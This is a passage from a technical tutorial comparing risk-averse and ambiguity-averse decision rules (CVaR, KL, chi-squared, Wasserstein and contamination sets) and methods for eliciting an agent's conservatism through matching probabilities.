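The left side describes a risk-averse agent that trusts p₀, and the right side a risk-neutral agent that considers every model but gives less weight to implausible ones.

To prove this, let q* be the model whose probabilities are proportional to p₀(x) × e^(−kx), which shifts probability towards low payoffs. Expanding the definitions shows that the expression in square brackets equals the left side plus (1/k) × KL(q, q*). This extra term is never negative and is zero when q = q*, so the minimum equals the left side.

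For the known action with k = 0.018, q* gives success a probability of only 0.14. The expected payoff under q* is about 14 and the penalty is about 16, which together make 30. The model behind this value is much more pessimistic than the 0.3 behind the maxmin value. An analyst who wants to infer an agent's worst-case model from its valuations therefore has to know whether the agent works with a limit or a penalty. (A limit on KL is possible too. Hau and colleagues describe the matching risk measure, entropic value-at-risk, and a limit of about 0.082 around 0.5 gives the range from 0.3 to 0.7 again.)

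Both matches are cases of a theorem that Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, take as their starting point. Restated for gains, it concerns valuations with three properties:

- higher payoffs never lower the value;
- adding a sure amount to every payoff adds that amount to the value;
- a blend of two actions is worth at least the same blend of their separate values.

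These valuations are called convex risk measures, and they are exactly the ones that can be written as a worst case over models with a penalty on each model. If doubling all payoffs also doubles the value, the risk measure is coherent. The penalty is then zero inside some set of models and infinite outside it, which gives the maxmin rule with payoffs in place of utilities. CVaR is coherent, while the exponential certainty equivalent is convex but not coherent.

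### Long sequences of decisions

Most agents make many decisions in a row. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which each action brings a payoff and moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The matches also hold in this setting, but each needs its own conditions.

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, considers an agent that makes a finite number of decisions and reapplies CVaR at each one. The agent averages over the worst fraction t of what could come next, where the value of each next state already includes the same caution about later steps. Osogami proves that this agent always has the same best actions as a risk-neutral agent that plans for the worst transition probabilities, if each probability may be up to 1/t times its nominal value. In the simplest version, the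 state and action determine the immediate payoff. If that payoff is random, the agent has to apply CVaR to it separately.

Osogami also allows weighted averages of CVaR over several fractions, because CVaR at a single fraction can ignore good outcomes. With t = 0.5, for example, an agent values every bet with known even odds at its lower payoff, however high the other payoff is. A weighted average can give bad outcomes much more weight without ignoring the good ones, and it also equals a worst case over a set of models.

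Applying CVaR at each step is much more cautious than applying it once to the total. Suppose an agent makes ten independent attempts, each of which pays 100 or 0 with known even odds:

| Valuation of ten attempts | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected total | 500 |
| Average over the worst 71.4% of totals | about 427 |
| CVaR with t = 71.4% at every step | 300 |

A cap of 1.4 at every step lets the probability of ten failures in a row rise to about 29 times its nominal value, since 1.4^10 is about 29. If the cap applies only once, to the whole sequence, that probability can rise to at most 1.4 times its nominal value. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) interprets CVaR of the total cost in this second way, as the expected cost under worst-case modelling errors with a given error budget. An observer who finds an agent very cautious over a long task should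 therefore check whether it applies the cap at each step or once to the whole task before concluding that its ambiguity set is large.

Exponential utility avoids this complication because it gives the same answer whether it is applied step by step or to the total. For the ten attempts with k = 0.018, that answer is 300. Osogami shows that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to planning for the worst case with a KL penalty at each step. His formula for the underlying identity multiplies the KL term by the risk coefficient instead of dividing by it, which appears to be a misprint.

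Finding the best policy for CVaR of the total is harder than Chow and colleagues thought. Their method works backwards through the task, tracking the tail fraction that applies in each state. Hau and colleagues show that this method correctly evaluates a fixed policy but can fail to find the best one, however finely it divides the fractions. The method lets the agent choose its best action after the worst-case fractions are assigned to the states, but a real policy must commit first. The calculated value can therefore be higher than any policy achieves. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example where the optimal policies for starting fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 take three different actions in the same state, even though the current fraction is 0.5 each time. A tester who compares an agent with such a method's output may be using the wrong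 standard.

Zhang and colleagues extend the match between risk-averse and robust agents to tasks of unlimited length with discounted payoffs. Their risk-averse agent applies a convex risk measure to the value of the next state. Their robust agent considers all transition probabilities and adds a penalty for distance from the nominal ones. If the penalty is the one the theorem pairs with the risk measure, both agents value every fixed policy equally and share an optimal policy. For randomised policies, the result also depends on the agent taking an ordinary average over its own random choice of action and being cautious only about what the environment does next. Under the older definition, which treats both kinds of randomness as risk, the matching set of models generally changes with the policy.

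The step-by-step matches also assume that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action, a condition called rectangularity. Ou and Bi (2024) explain in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that rectangularity makes robust problems tractable but that researchers have criticised it as too conservative. It rules out, for instance, a single unknown failure rate that applies to every step. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) find in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that without rectangularity, working backwards can fail when the agent could learn about a fixed but unknown environment from its own history. An agent that knows the odds has nothing of this kind to learn, and this difference makes it possible to distinguish caution about probabilities from risk aversion.

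### Changing only what the agent knows

The test varies how much the agent knows about a probability while keeping the prizes and the agent's best guess of that probability fixed. Risk aversion depends on those fixed quantities, so its effect should stay the same, whereas the effect of ambiguity aversion should fade as the agent learns more.

The uniform belief that Van Oosten and Wang update on balanced outcomes suits this test. It starts as Beta(1,1), and each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second. It becomes Beta(3,3) after two of each and Beta(6,6) after five of each. The mean stays at 0.5 as the belief narrows, but only if successes and failures are equal in number.

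The table shows what several agents would pay for a bet that pays 100 on success. The first two agents average over the least favourable 60% of their belief about the success probability, as the ambiguity iron does with β = 0.4.

| Agent | Beta(1,1) | Beta(3,3) | Beta(6,6) | Known 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, averse to ambiguity | 30 | 37 | 41 | 50 |
| Square-root utility, averse to ambiguity | 9 | 14 | 17 | 25 |
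| CVaR with t = 71.4%, ignores ambiguity | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Risk-neutral maxmin, range 0.3 to 0.7 unless odds are stated | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

The first and third agents' amounts are indistinguishable when the agents have no data and far apart once they know the odds. The second agent's amounts are much lower than the first's, but both agents have the same matching probabilities, about 0.30, 0.37, 0.41 and 0.50. The CVaR agent's matching probability is 0.5 throughout. Asking for matching probabilities therefore removes the effect of risk attitude without requiring an estimate of the utility function.

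The last column is necessary because the fourth agent's valuations don't respond to data, so it would look purely risk-averse from the first three columns alone. The full test still can't distinguish risk aversion from a robust policy that applies a fixed radius around the nominal model even when the odds are known. With a radius of 0.2, this policy values the bet at 30 in every column, as the CVaR agent does.

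Prizes have to stay fixed because changing them lets risk attitude affect the choice. *Aggregate then evaluate* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 blue or yellow ones in unknown proportion. A bet on red pays $4, a bet on blue $6 and a bet on yellow $5, and the alternative is a sure $1. Suppose two people both give blue a weight of 0.25 and yellow a weight of 0.28. The first is risk-neutral and ranks the bets blue, yellow, red, with the sure dollar last. The second has square-root utility and ranks all four options in the opposite order. The second person seems to avoid the ambiguous colours and the first to seek them out, although they treat the ambiguity identically.

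### Pessimistic beliefs

An agent may simply expect to fail. Suppose a risk-neutral agent is indifferent to ambiguity but starts with the belief Beta(1,2), whose mean is one third. It values the bet on success at 33 with no data, 43 after two successes and two failures, and 46 after five of each. These values rise towards 50 much as the ambiguity-averse agent's do, but only because the data make its initial belief less pessimistic.

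The check is to also offer a bet on failure with the same prize. The pessimist values that bet at 67, 57 and 54, so its two valuations add up to 100 every time. The risk-neutral, ambiguity-averse agent undervalues both bets, and its totals are about 60, 75 and 82. Van Oosten and Wang apply the same logic to their urn, where the weights on blue and yellow should add up to the known two thirds. A lower total, such as the 0.53 in their example, indicates ambiguity aversion.

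The totals should again be sums of matching probabilities rather than monetary values. The CVaR agent values a bet on heads and a bet on tails of a fair coin at 30 each. The total of 60 would wrongly suggest that the agent is averse to ambiguity, even though its matching probabilities add up to one.

The check fails if the agent suspects that someone will rig the odds against whichever bet it picks. An experimenter can reduce this suspicion by fixing the contents of the urn before the agent chooses a side and making sure the agent knows they are fixed.

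### Dislike of compound lotteries

A compound lottery has prizes that are themselves lotteries. For example, an experimenter could draw a success probability uniformly between 0 and 1, then run the bet with that probability. An agent that knows the whole procedure faces no ambiguity, because the overall chance of winning is exactly 0.5. Some agents may still value this bet below a single draw with even odds, because they dislike the extra stage or fail to combine the probabilities. Their lower valuation would look like ambiguity aversion in the information test.

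Van Oosten and Wang's framework represents a stated lottery over models in the same way as an agent's own uncertainty about them, and its neutral agent averages the models into one. Anyone who fails to combine the probabilities of the models with the probabilities each model assigns to outcomes will therefore count as averse to ambiguity.

An experimenter can isolate caution about unknown probabilities by adding a two-stage bet with stated odds. The agent gives a matching probability for this bet and for a bet with unknown odds, which is the chance of winning that would make a simple bet for the same prize equally attractive. Both bets have a best-guess probability of 0.5. Suppose the agent answers 0.45 for the two-stage bet and 0.35 for the bet with unknown odds. The agent gives up 0.05 even when every probability is stated, so at most the remaining 0.10 is evidence of caution about unknown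 probabilities. If both answers were 0.35, the experiment would provide no evidence that missing information matters to the agent.

### Random choice

Careless or random answers can look like any attitude toward ambiguity, depending on how the experimenter asks the questions. Experimenters commonly use a list of choices between the ambiguous bet and a known chance of the same prize, with the known chance rising from row to row. An agent that picks at random chooses the ambiguous bet in about half the rows. If the list runs from 0 to 100%, the agent's apparent matching probability is about 0.5, which looks neutral, but if the list stops at 50%, it is about 0.25, which looks strongly averse to ambiguity.

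The experimenter can check the result by running both lists, since a real attitude shouldn't change with the range of the list. The experimenter can also repeat questions, swap the order of the options, and include choices with an obvious answer, such as a 60% chance against a 40% chance of the same prize. If an agent often gets the obvious choices wrong, its answers aren't usable evidence about ambiguity.

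Statistical models usually handle errors with a sensitivity parameter. At zero, the agent chooses at random, and as the parameter grows, the agent more reliably picks the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses such a model to study choices by language models, including choices between Ellsberg-style urns, and argues that the model can't separate ambiguity attitude from distorted beliefs or noise.

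Suppose an agent values a bet that pays 100 on success and a bet that pays 100 on failure at 30 each. A model that allows a separate belief for each bet fits the agent perfectly, with high sensitivity and a winning probability of 0.3 for both bets. If the model requires the two probabilities to add up to one, the best fit is 0.5 for each. The agent's preference for a known 40% chance over either bet then looks like a mistake, and the estimated sensitivity falls. The agent is wrongly described as pessimistic in the first case and as noisy in the second.

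The first case could arise in practice. Helzner's application describes each of 30 gambles by 32 numerical features, so little besides the model's prior assumptions limits the pattern of beliefs it can assign to the gambles. Bets on an event and its complement are informative only if the model links the two beliefs.

Helzner recommends a model with an explicit parameter for ambiguity attitude, such as maxmin or alpha-maxmin. Fitting one is awkward because the minimum over a set of models has kinks that standard estimation methods handle badly. Smoothing the kinks adds another parameter, which is hard to distinguish from sensitivity. In Helzner's simulations, adding choices with known odds made the utility function identifiable in principle but narrowed the uncertainty about it by less than 1%. This is a good reason to use the same two prizes in every question, so that the comparison doesn't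 depend on the utility function.

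## Comparing rules whose formula is known

A developer who writes a robust planner knows its rule, its nominal model and the size of its ambiguity set, so they don't have to infer the rule from choices that may reflect noise or distorted beliefs. Comparing two such planners is still difficult because the parameters that control their caution have different units and scales.

### Six ambiguity sets

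Most rules in distributionally robust optimisation take the worst case over models near the nominal model p₀. They differ in what counts as near. Each of the common sets contains every model q that meets one of these conditions:

- contamination: q = (1 − ε) × p₀ + ε × m, where m can be any model at all;
- total variation: q and p₀ disagree about the probability of any event by at most r;
- KL: KL(q, p₀) ≤ r, where KL is the relative entropy from the previous section, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm);
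- chi-squared: the sum of (q(x) − p₀(x))²/p₀(x) over all outcomes is at most r;
- capped ratio: q(x) ≤ c × p₀(x) for every outcome x;
- Wasserstein: turning p₀ into q costs at most r, where moving some probability costs the amount moved times the distance moved.

The contamination share ε is the fraction of cases in which the nominal model could be completely wrong. Kuhn and colleagues note that if a fraction r of the data comes from an arbitrary source, no event's probability changes by more than r. The contamination set therefore lies inside the total-variation set with radius ε. The capped-ratio set matches CVaR. For the Wasserstein distance, Kuhn and colleagues compare the two models to piles of sand, and the radius limits how much reshaping can be done to turn one pile into the other. Of the six sets, only the Wasserstein set needs a distance between outcomes.

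*Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (Jin, Laeven and den Hertog, 2025) uses a family of distances called φ-divergences. Each is the sum of p₀(x) × φ(q(x)/p₀(x)) over all outcomes x, where p₀(x) is the nominal probability, q(x) is the alternative probability, and φ is a convex function that equals zero at 1. Total variation uses φ(s) = ½|s − 1|, KL uses s ln s − s + 1, and chi-squared uses (s − 1)². All three depend on how much each outcome's probability changes relative to its nominal value, not on how far apart the outcomes are.

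### The same number in different sets

The action from the earlier sections pays 100 or 0 with nominal even odds. When each parameter is set to 0.2, a risk-neutral agent values the action at 40 with a contamination share, 30 with a total-variation radius, 28 with chi-squared and 19 with KL. A ratio cap of 0.2 is impossible, because probabilities that are all at most a fifth of their nominal values can't add up to one. For the Wasserstein set, the value depends on how distance is measured. It is 30 if success and failure are one unit apart, and 49.8 if the distance between them is the difference in payoff, 100.

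Differing conventions also make radii harder to compare. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019) lists total variation separately from "variation distance", which is the sum of the absolute differences and is twice as large. With a radius of 0.2, the action is worth 40 under variation distance, compared with 30 under total variation. KL also changes when its two arguments are swapped. Kuhn and colleagues call the set with the reversed order a likelihood set, and it needs a radius of 0.087 to lower the action's value to 30, compared with 0.082 for the usual order.

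A larger penalty parameter makes an agent less cautious because it discourages the agent from considering distant models, whereas a larger radius makes the agent more cautious.

Designers often choose the radius so that the set contains the true model with a stated level of confidence. Jin and colleagues give a large-sample formula in which the radius is proportional to the second derivative of φ at 1. That derivative is 1 for KL and 2 for chi-squared, so a chi-squared radius must be twice the KL radius to give the same confidence. *A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems* (2021) plots the radii that several distances need at the same confidence levels. In its simulations the formula for total variation is almost tight, while the others are reasonable approximations, so some radii contain more slack than others. Two sets with the same confidence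 level can still lower an agent's valuations by different amounts.

### A common set of test actions

A fair comparison looks at what the rules do to the same actions:

1. Fix one nominal model for each test action and one utility function for all the agents, so that any remaining difference comes from ambiguity.
2. Choose test actions that resemble the ones the agents will face. Include reliable actions and long shots, small and large prizes, actions with more than two outcomes, and a failure that the nominal model treats as impossible.
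3. For each rule and action, calculate the value and find the worst-case model.
4. Report the drop, which is the nominal value minus the rule's value, and the shift, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the worst-case and nominal probabilities.

The shift uses the same distance for every rule, even if the rule itself uses a different one. For an action with two outcomes, the shift is the change in the probability of success.

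The calculations below assume risk-neutral agents. Each action pays 100 on success and 0 on failure, and p is its nominal probability of success. The parameters of the five rules in the table are set so that each rule values the even-odds action (p = 0.5) at 30. The same parameters are then used to value an action that nearly always succeeds and one that usually fails. Where a formula gives a negative number, the value is set to 0.

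| Rule | Parameter | Formula for the value | p = 0.95 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | none | 100p | 95 | 50 | 20 |
| Contamination | ε = 0.4 | 100(1 − ε)p | 57 | 30 | 12 |
| Total variation | r = 0.2 | 100(p − r) | 75 | 30 | 0 |
| KL | r = 0.082 | found numerically | 84 | 30 | 6 |
| Chi-squared | r = 0.16 | 100(p − √(r × p(1 − p))) | 86 | 30 | 4 |
| Capped ratio | c = 1.4 | 100(1 − c(1 − p)) | 93 | 30 | 0 |

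At even odds, all five sets allow the same success probabilities, from 0.3 to 0.7. Set inclusion therefore ranks the five agents as equally ambiguity averse on this event, and no bet on it could distinguish them.

For the reliable action, the drops are 38, 20, 11, 9 and 2. The largest is 19 times the smallest, although the same parameters gave equal drops at even odds. The contamination rule always removes 40% of the success probability, which raises the chance of failure from 5% to 43%. The capped-ratio rule can multiply the chance of failure by at most 1.4, which raises it only to 7%.

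The order of these two rules reverses when success is unlikely. The action with p = 0.2 has an 80% chance of failure, and 1.4 times that exceeds 100%, so the capped-ratio agent treats failure as certain. The contamination agent still values the action at 12, more than any of the other four agents do. An evaluation with only unlikely successes would therefore rank the five rules in nearly the reverse order from one with only reliable actions.

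The KL and chi-squared radii are 0.082 and 0.16, close to the one-to-two ratio that equal confidence requires. The two rules still differ by about 2 points on each of the other two actions, in opposite directions.

A few comparisons hold for every action. A chi-squared set with radius r always lies inside a total-variation set with radius ½√r. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the sum of |q(x) − p₀(x)| to the square root of the sum of (q(x) − p₀(x))²/p₀(x). With r = 0.16, the total-variation radius is 0.2, so the total-variation rule in the table is at least as cautious as the chi-squared rule about any action under any nominal model. The 2019 review uses such relations when it recommends variation distance as a safe approximation to several φ-divergence sets. No such relation holds between total variation at 0.2 and a ratio cap of 1.4. The total-variation rule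 gives the lower value at p = 0.95, but at p = 0.3 it gives 10 and the capped-ratio rule gives 2.

### Failures that the nominal model rules out

If the nominal model gives an action probability 1 of succeeding, the action is worth 60 under the contamination rule in the table and 80 under the total-variation rule. It is worth 100 under the KL, chi-squared and capped-ratio rules, because they limit how much a probability can grow relative to its nominal value, so a failure with nominal probability zero stays at zero. An agent that follows one of these three rules can be quite cautious about failures it knows of but take no precaution against one that its model omits.

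Software often builds the nominal model from past data, which gives every outcome missing from the data a probability of zero. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that KL sets typically fail as confidence sets for the unknown distribution for a similar reason, while a Wasserstein set around the same data also includes continuous distributions, which can produce values not yet observed. Total-variation sets come in two versions, and Kuhn and colleagues report that most of the literature uses the restricted one, which excludes outcomes with zero nominal probability. With that version, the total-variation agent would also value the action at 100. Testing a planner on an action that can fail in a way the nominal model omits shows which version the planner uses.

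### Same shift, different drop

For a risk-neutral agent that takes the worst case over a set, the drop on a two-outcome bet equals the prize times the shift. This equality does not hold when an action has more than two outcomes. Suppose an action pays 100 with probability 0.5, 80 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.05. Its nominal value is 86.

The total-variation rule moves 0.2 of probability from the best outcome to the worst, which gives a value of 66. The capped-ratio rule raises the probability of 0 from 0.05 to 0.07 and the probability of 80 from 0.45 to 0.63, leaving 0.3 for the best outcome. It also moves 0.2 of probability in total, but most of that goes to an outcome only slightly worse than the best, so the value is about 80. The two rules would look equally pessimistic if only the probability shift were reported, although the first lowers the value by 20 and the second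 by between 5 and 6.

Kuhn and colleagues' formula for total variation makes it clear why the first agent loses so much. For gains it reads:

value = r × lowest possible payoff + (1 − r) × average payoff over the worst fraction 1 − r

If the best outcome has a probability of at least r, the drop is r times the gap between the best and the lowest payoff. For contamination, the drop is ε times the gap between the average and the lowest payoff. Both drops depend on the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is. If payoffs have no lower limit, both rules value every ambiguous action at minus infinity, so the designer has to impose a floor. That floor then matters as much for the agent's conservatism as r or ε.

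### Penalties and the size of the stakes

The KL-penalty rule from the previous section has a penalty of θ × KL(q, p₀), where θ is that section's 1/k. Jin and colleagues credit this rule to the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent. With θ = 55.6, a risk-neutral agent again values the even-odds action at 30.

The penalty rule's worst-case model gives success a probability of only about 0.14, compared with 0.3 for the five rules in the table. Setting θ = 118 instead raises this probability to 0.3, but the agent then values the action at about 40. The penalty rule can therefore match either the other rules' value for this action or their worst-case model, but not both.

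The two numbers can also rank rules differently. On the reliable action with p = 0.95, the agent with θ = 55.6 has a value of 87.5, so by the drop it is less cautious than the KL agent at 84 and the chi-squared agent at 86. Its worst-case probability of success is 0.76, so by the shift it is much more pessimistic than either and almost level with the total-variation agent at 0.75. The drop better predicts what an agent would pay or refuse, because the agent's choices follow its values. The worst-case model describes the scenario the agent is guarding against, so an engineer can use it to check whether that scenario is plausible.

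Jin and colleagues note that a penalty rule and a rule with a fixed radius lead to the same decision for one specific θ. That θ depends on the problem, including the size of the payoffs. The next table shows the value of a bet with nominal even odds as a share of the prize. The last column is for a Wasserstein agent that has a radius of 20 in units of payoff and considers only the payoffs 0 and the prize.

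| Prize | The five rules above | KL penalty, θ = 55.6 | Wasserstein, radius 20 in payoff units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 48% | 0% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 4% | 48% |

Under the five rules, the value of the gamble rises in proportion to the prize, and the worst-case models stay the same. The penalty agent is almost neutral for a prize of 10, with a worst-case success probability of 0.46, but for a prize of 1,000 that probability is below two in a hundred million. The value this agent places on the gamble levels off at θ × ln 2, or about 39, because the penalty for assuming certain failure is no higher than that. The agent would therefore keep a sure 40 rather than take an even chance of any prize, however large.

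The Wasserstein agent becomes less cautious as the prize grows. It always allows for a loss of 20 units of expected payoff, which is more than a small bet is worth but hardly matters for a large one. If it measured the distance between success and failure as one unit whatever the prize, a radius of 0.2 would give 30% in every row. A tester who uses small stakes could find the penalty agent nearly neutral and the Wasserstein agent extremely cautious, then see the opposite in deployment with large ones. Expressing the payoffs in cents instead of dollars has the same effect as multiplying the prize by 100, unless the designer also rescales θ and the radius.

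### What small KL sets penalise

When the set is small, a simple formula shows which actions an agent with a KL radius marks down. Write the alternative model as q(x) = p₀(x) × (1 + f(x)), where f is a small adjustment that averages zero under p₀. Then KL(q, p₀) is approximately half the average of f², so the radius limits the average of f² to about 2r. The change in expected payoff is the average of f(x) × (x − mean). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most harmful adjustment is proportional to the payoff's distance from the mean, with the sign reversed:

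f(x) = −√(2r) × (x − mean)/standard deviation

Substituting it gives

value ≈ mean − √(2r × variance)

Kuhn and colleagues prove a version of this for bounded payoffs and any smooth φ-divergence. Only the factor in front of r changes, and for chi-squared it is 1 instead of 2. Very small sets of these kinds therefore penalise the same actions and differ only in scale. The chi-squared formula, mean − √(r × variance), is also a lower bound on the agent's value at every radius. Total variation doesn't fit the pattern because its φ has a corner at 1.

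With a radius of 0.005, the formula gives 92.8 for the action with p = 0.95, and the exact value is 92.7. The formula is less accurate with the table's radius of 0.082, where it gives 86 and the exact value is 84. For the action with p = 0.2 at that same radius, the formula gives 4, below the exact value of 6. The full KL rule gives somewhat lower values than the formula when losses are rare and somewhat higher values when gains are rare.

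The variance doesn't distinguish between good and bad surprises. An action with a 95% chance of a payoff of 100 has the same variance as one with a 5% chance, so with a radius of 0.005 each loses about 2.2 from its expected payoff. This is 2% of the reliable action's expected payoff and 44% of the long shot's. A developer who chooses a small KL set to protect against rare disasters therefore also gets an agent that avoids long shots with no downside. Since investors commonly penalise standard deviation when they know the odds, the values this agent assigns to actions look like ordinary risk aversion.

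### What Wasserstein sets penalise

A Wasserstein set penalises sensitivity. Suppose the payoff depends on some quantity z, such as demand or temperature, and never changes by more than L for each unit of z. L is called the Lipschitz constant. Moving a probability w over a distance d lowers the expected payoff by at most w × d × L, and the radius limits the total of w × d to r. Therefore

value ≥ mean − r × L

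According to Kuhn and colleagues, the two sides are equal if z can take any value and the payoff is concave in z (its graph is a straight line or bends downwards). They warn that L can be very hard to compute for complicated payoffs.

A firm choosing between two cities illustrates how the Wasserstein formula differs from the KL formula. In the first city it expects to sell 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20, and earns 1 per unit. In the second it expects to sell 25 units, with a standard deviation of 5, and earns 4 per unit. Each city therefore offers an expected profit of 100 with a standard deviation of 20. With a KL radius of 0.02, the firm values both cities at 96. The KL formula is exact here because sales are normally distributed and profit is linear in sales. With a Wasserstein radius of 2 units of sales, the firm values the first city at 98 and the second at 92, because the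 same error in forecasting sales reduces profit four times as much in the second.

This applies to the Wasserstein distance as defined above. Another version squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root. For smooth payoffs and small radii, Kuhn and colleagues' results then give a drop of about r times the root-mean-square slope under the nominal model. If a payoff is flat in 99% of cases and has a slope of 10 in the remaining 1%, the first version can subtract up to 10r and the second only about r. Two planners with a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 can therefore subtract very different amounts for the same rare, steep change in payoff if they use different versions.

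The cliff matters in the planning problem that *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain why Wasserstein planners overspend. An electricity planner decides how much generating capacity to add before knowing demand, which is usually 1, 1.5 or 2 but has a 1% chance of reaching 4. Supplying a unit costs 1 and failing to supply one costs 10. With enough capacity to meet a demand of 2, a Wasserstein radius of 0.15 raises the weight on the extreme event from 1% to 8.5%. Without the extreme event, the same radius raises the weight on the worst ordinary demand from 33% to 63%, a much larger rise in percentage points, but less than a doubling.

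Both results follow from the slope of the cost function. Each unit of demand above 2 costs 10, so the bound allows the expected cost to rise by at most 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. The worst case reaches this limit by moving 7.5 percentage points of probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4. When demand never exceeds capacity, the steepest slope is 1 and the cost rises by only 0.15. The bound doesn't depend on the nominal probability of the extreme event. If that probability were 0.1% instead of 1%, the worst case could still move 7.5 points, and the planner would plan for a probability of 7.6%, 76 times the nominal one.

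To remedy this, Shen and colleagues use a distance that is 3% Wasserstein and 97% KL, so that multiplying a small probability adds a lot to the distance. The weight on the extreme event is then 4.79%. Their worst-case probabilities imply a radius of about 0.04 on this combined scale. With the Wasserstein set's radius of 0.15, the combined set would allow a weight of about 10% and be the more pessimistic of the two. The improvement therefore depends on choosing comparable radii, which they propose matching by confidence level, using repeated resampling of the data.

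A lower weight may not change the decision either. In this example, a unit of extra capacity costs 0.4 and saves 9 if the extreme event occurs, so it is worth building if the planner gives that event a weight above about 4.4%. The nominal planner builds only 0.5 units of extra capacity. The Wasserstein planner builds the maximum of 1.5, and a planner with the combined distance and the implied radius of 0.04 would also build 1.5, because the weight it gives the event is still just above 4.4%.

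## Eliciting conservatism from choices

A tester often can't inspect an agent's decision rule, but can still measure its conservatism by asking it to choose between bets on uncertain events and lotteries with the same prizes and stated odds.

### Finding matching probabilities

The matching probability of an event is the stated chance of a prize that the agent finds exactly as good as winning that prize if the event happens. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, use it to measure attitudes to natural events, such as movements in share prices, as well as to urns. A tester can proceed as follows:

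1. Choose three events of which exactly one will happen, such as a parcel arriving today, tomorrow or later. The agent must have no influence over them, because an agent that wins money if the parcel is late has a reason to delay it.
2. For each event, write a list of choices between a bet that pays 100 if the event happens and a lottery that pays 100 with a stated chance. Let the stated chance rise from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points.
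3. Find the row where the agent switches from the bet to the lottery. If it takes the bet against a 25% chance and the lottery against a 30% chance, record the midpoint, 0.275.
4. Do the same for the opposite of each event. The opposite of "today" is "tomorrow or later", so this step covers all three pairs of events.
5. Check monotonicity. A pair wins whenever either of its members does, so its matching probability shouldn't be lower than theirs. Repeat one or two lists to see whether the answers are stable.

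Experimenters usually pay human participants for one choice, drawn at random at the end. Other payment rules can distort the answers. Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues (2026) describe urn experiments in which participants named the largest stake they would pay to play (*An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity*). A higher stake improved their chance of being selected, and those selected paid what they had named. Kratochvíl and colleagues warn that these stakes aren't strict measures of willingness to pay. Someone who values a bet at 50 gains nothing by playing for 50, so she has a reason to name less, which would make her look more cautious than she is. A choice list removes that reason because her answers don't affect the terms of the bet.

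Paying for one randomly selected choice lets an agent hedge across questions. Suppose a maxmin agent puts the probability of success between 0.3 and 0.7. In one question it can take a known 40% chance or bet on success, and in another it can take a known 40% chance or bet on failure. If it treats the questions separately, it takes the known chance both times. If it plans for both together, it can choose both bets, which gives it an overall chance of one half whatever the true odds, and the tester will wrongly record it as neutral. This is the same hedge as in Raiffa's coin toss, with the random choice of question replacing the coin. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Belief hedges*, think that most people treat each choice in isolation, because hedging this way takes a lot of sophistication. A tester who can restart the agent between questions and pay for each one separately doesn't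 have to rely on that assumption.

### Why utility drops out

Take the action that pays 100 or 0 with a success probability between 0.3 and 0.7. A maxmin agent with utility function u values it at

0.3 × u(100) + 0.7 × u(0)

and values a lottery with a stated chance p of winning 100 at

p × u(100) + (1 − p) × u(0)

If the agent prefers 100 to 0, these are equal only when p = 0.3, whatever the shape of u. The risk-neutral maxmin agent and the one with square-root utility therefore both match at 0.3, even though their certainty equivalents differ. By the same argument, both agents with the single belief 0.5 match at 0.5.

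Distorted attitudes to known probabilities also cancel out of the matching probability. If an agent values a bet on a fair coin and a bet on an unknown urn equally, each at a quarter of the prize, its matching probability for the urn bet is 0.5. The agent counts as neutral because the benchmark for the urn bet is a known lottery, as in Epstein's definition.

The size of the prize can still matter, because some smooth agents grow more cautious as the stakes rise. A tester should keep the prize fixed within each measurement, then repeat the measurement with a different prize to see whether the agent's caution changes.

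### Two indexes for three events

A low matching probability might only mean that the agent thinks the event unlikely. Baillon, Huang and colleagues remove the effect of beliefs by averaging. Let m_s be the average matching probability of the three single events and m_c the average for the three pairs. Their index of ambiguity aversion is

b = 1 − m_c − m_s

and their index of insensitivity is

a = 3 × (1/3 − (m_c − m_s))

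An ambiguity-neutral agent's matching probabilities equal its beliefs. The matching probabilities of the three single events then add up to 1 and average 1/3. Each event belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' matching probabilities add up to 2 and average 2/3. Both indexes are therefore zero, whatever the agent believes about the parcel.

A positive b means the agent gives up some chance of winning to avoid ambiguous bets. A positive a means its matching probabilities respond too little to differences in likelihood, so it values a bet on a pair of events little more than a bet on one of them.

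Suppose an agent uses the alpha-maxmin rule with α = 0.8 and a contamination share of 0.4, meaning that its nominal model could be completely wrong in 40% of cases. Its nominal probabilities are 0.5 for today, 0.3 for tomorrow and 0.2 for later. For "today", the lowest probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the highest is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The matching probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

| Event | Nominal probability | Matching probability | Matching probability of the opposite | Total |
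|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Tomorrow | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Later | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

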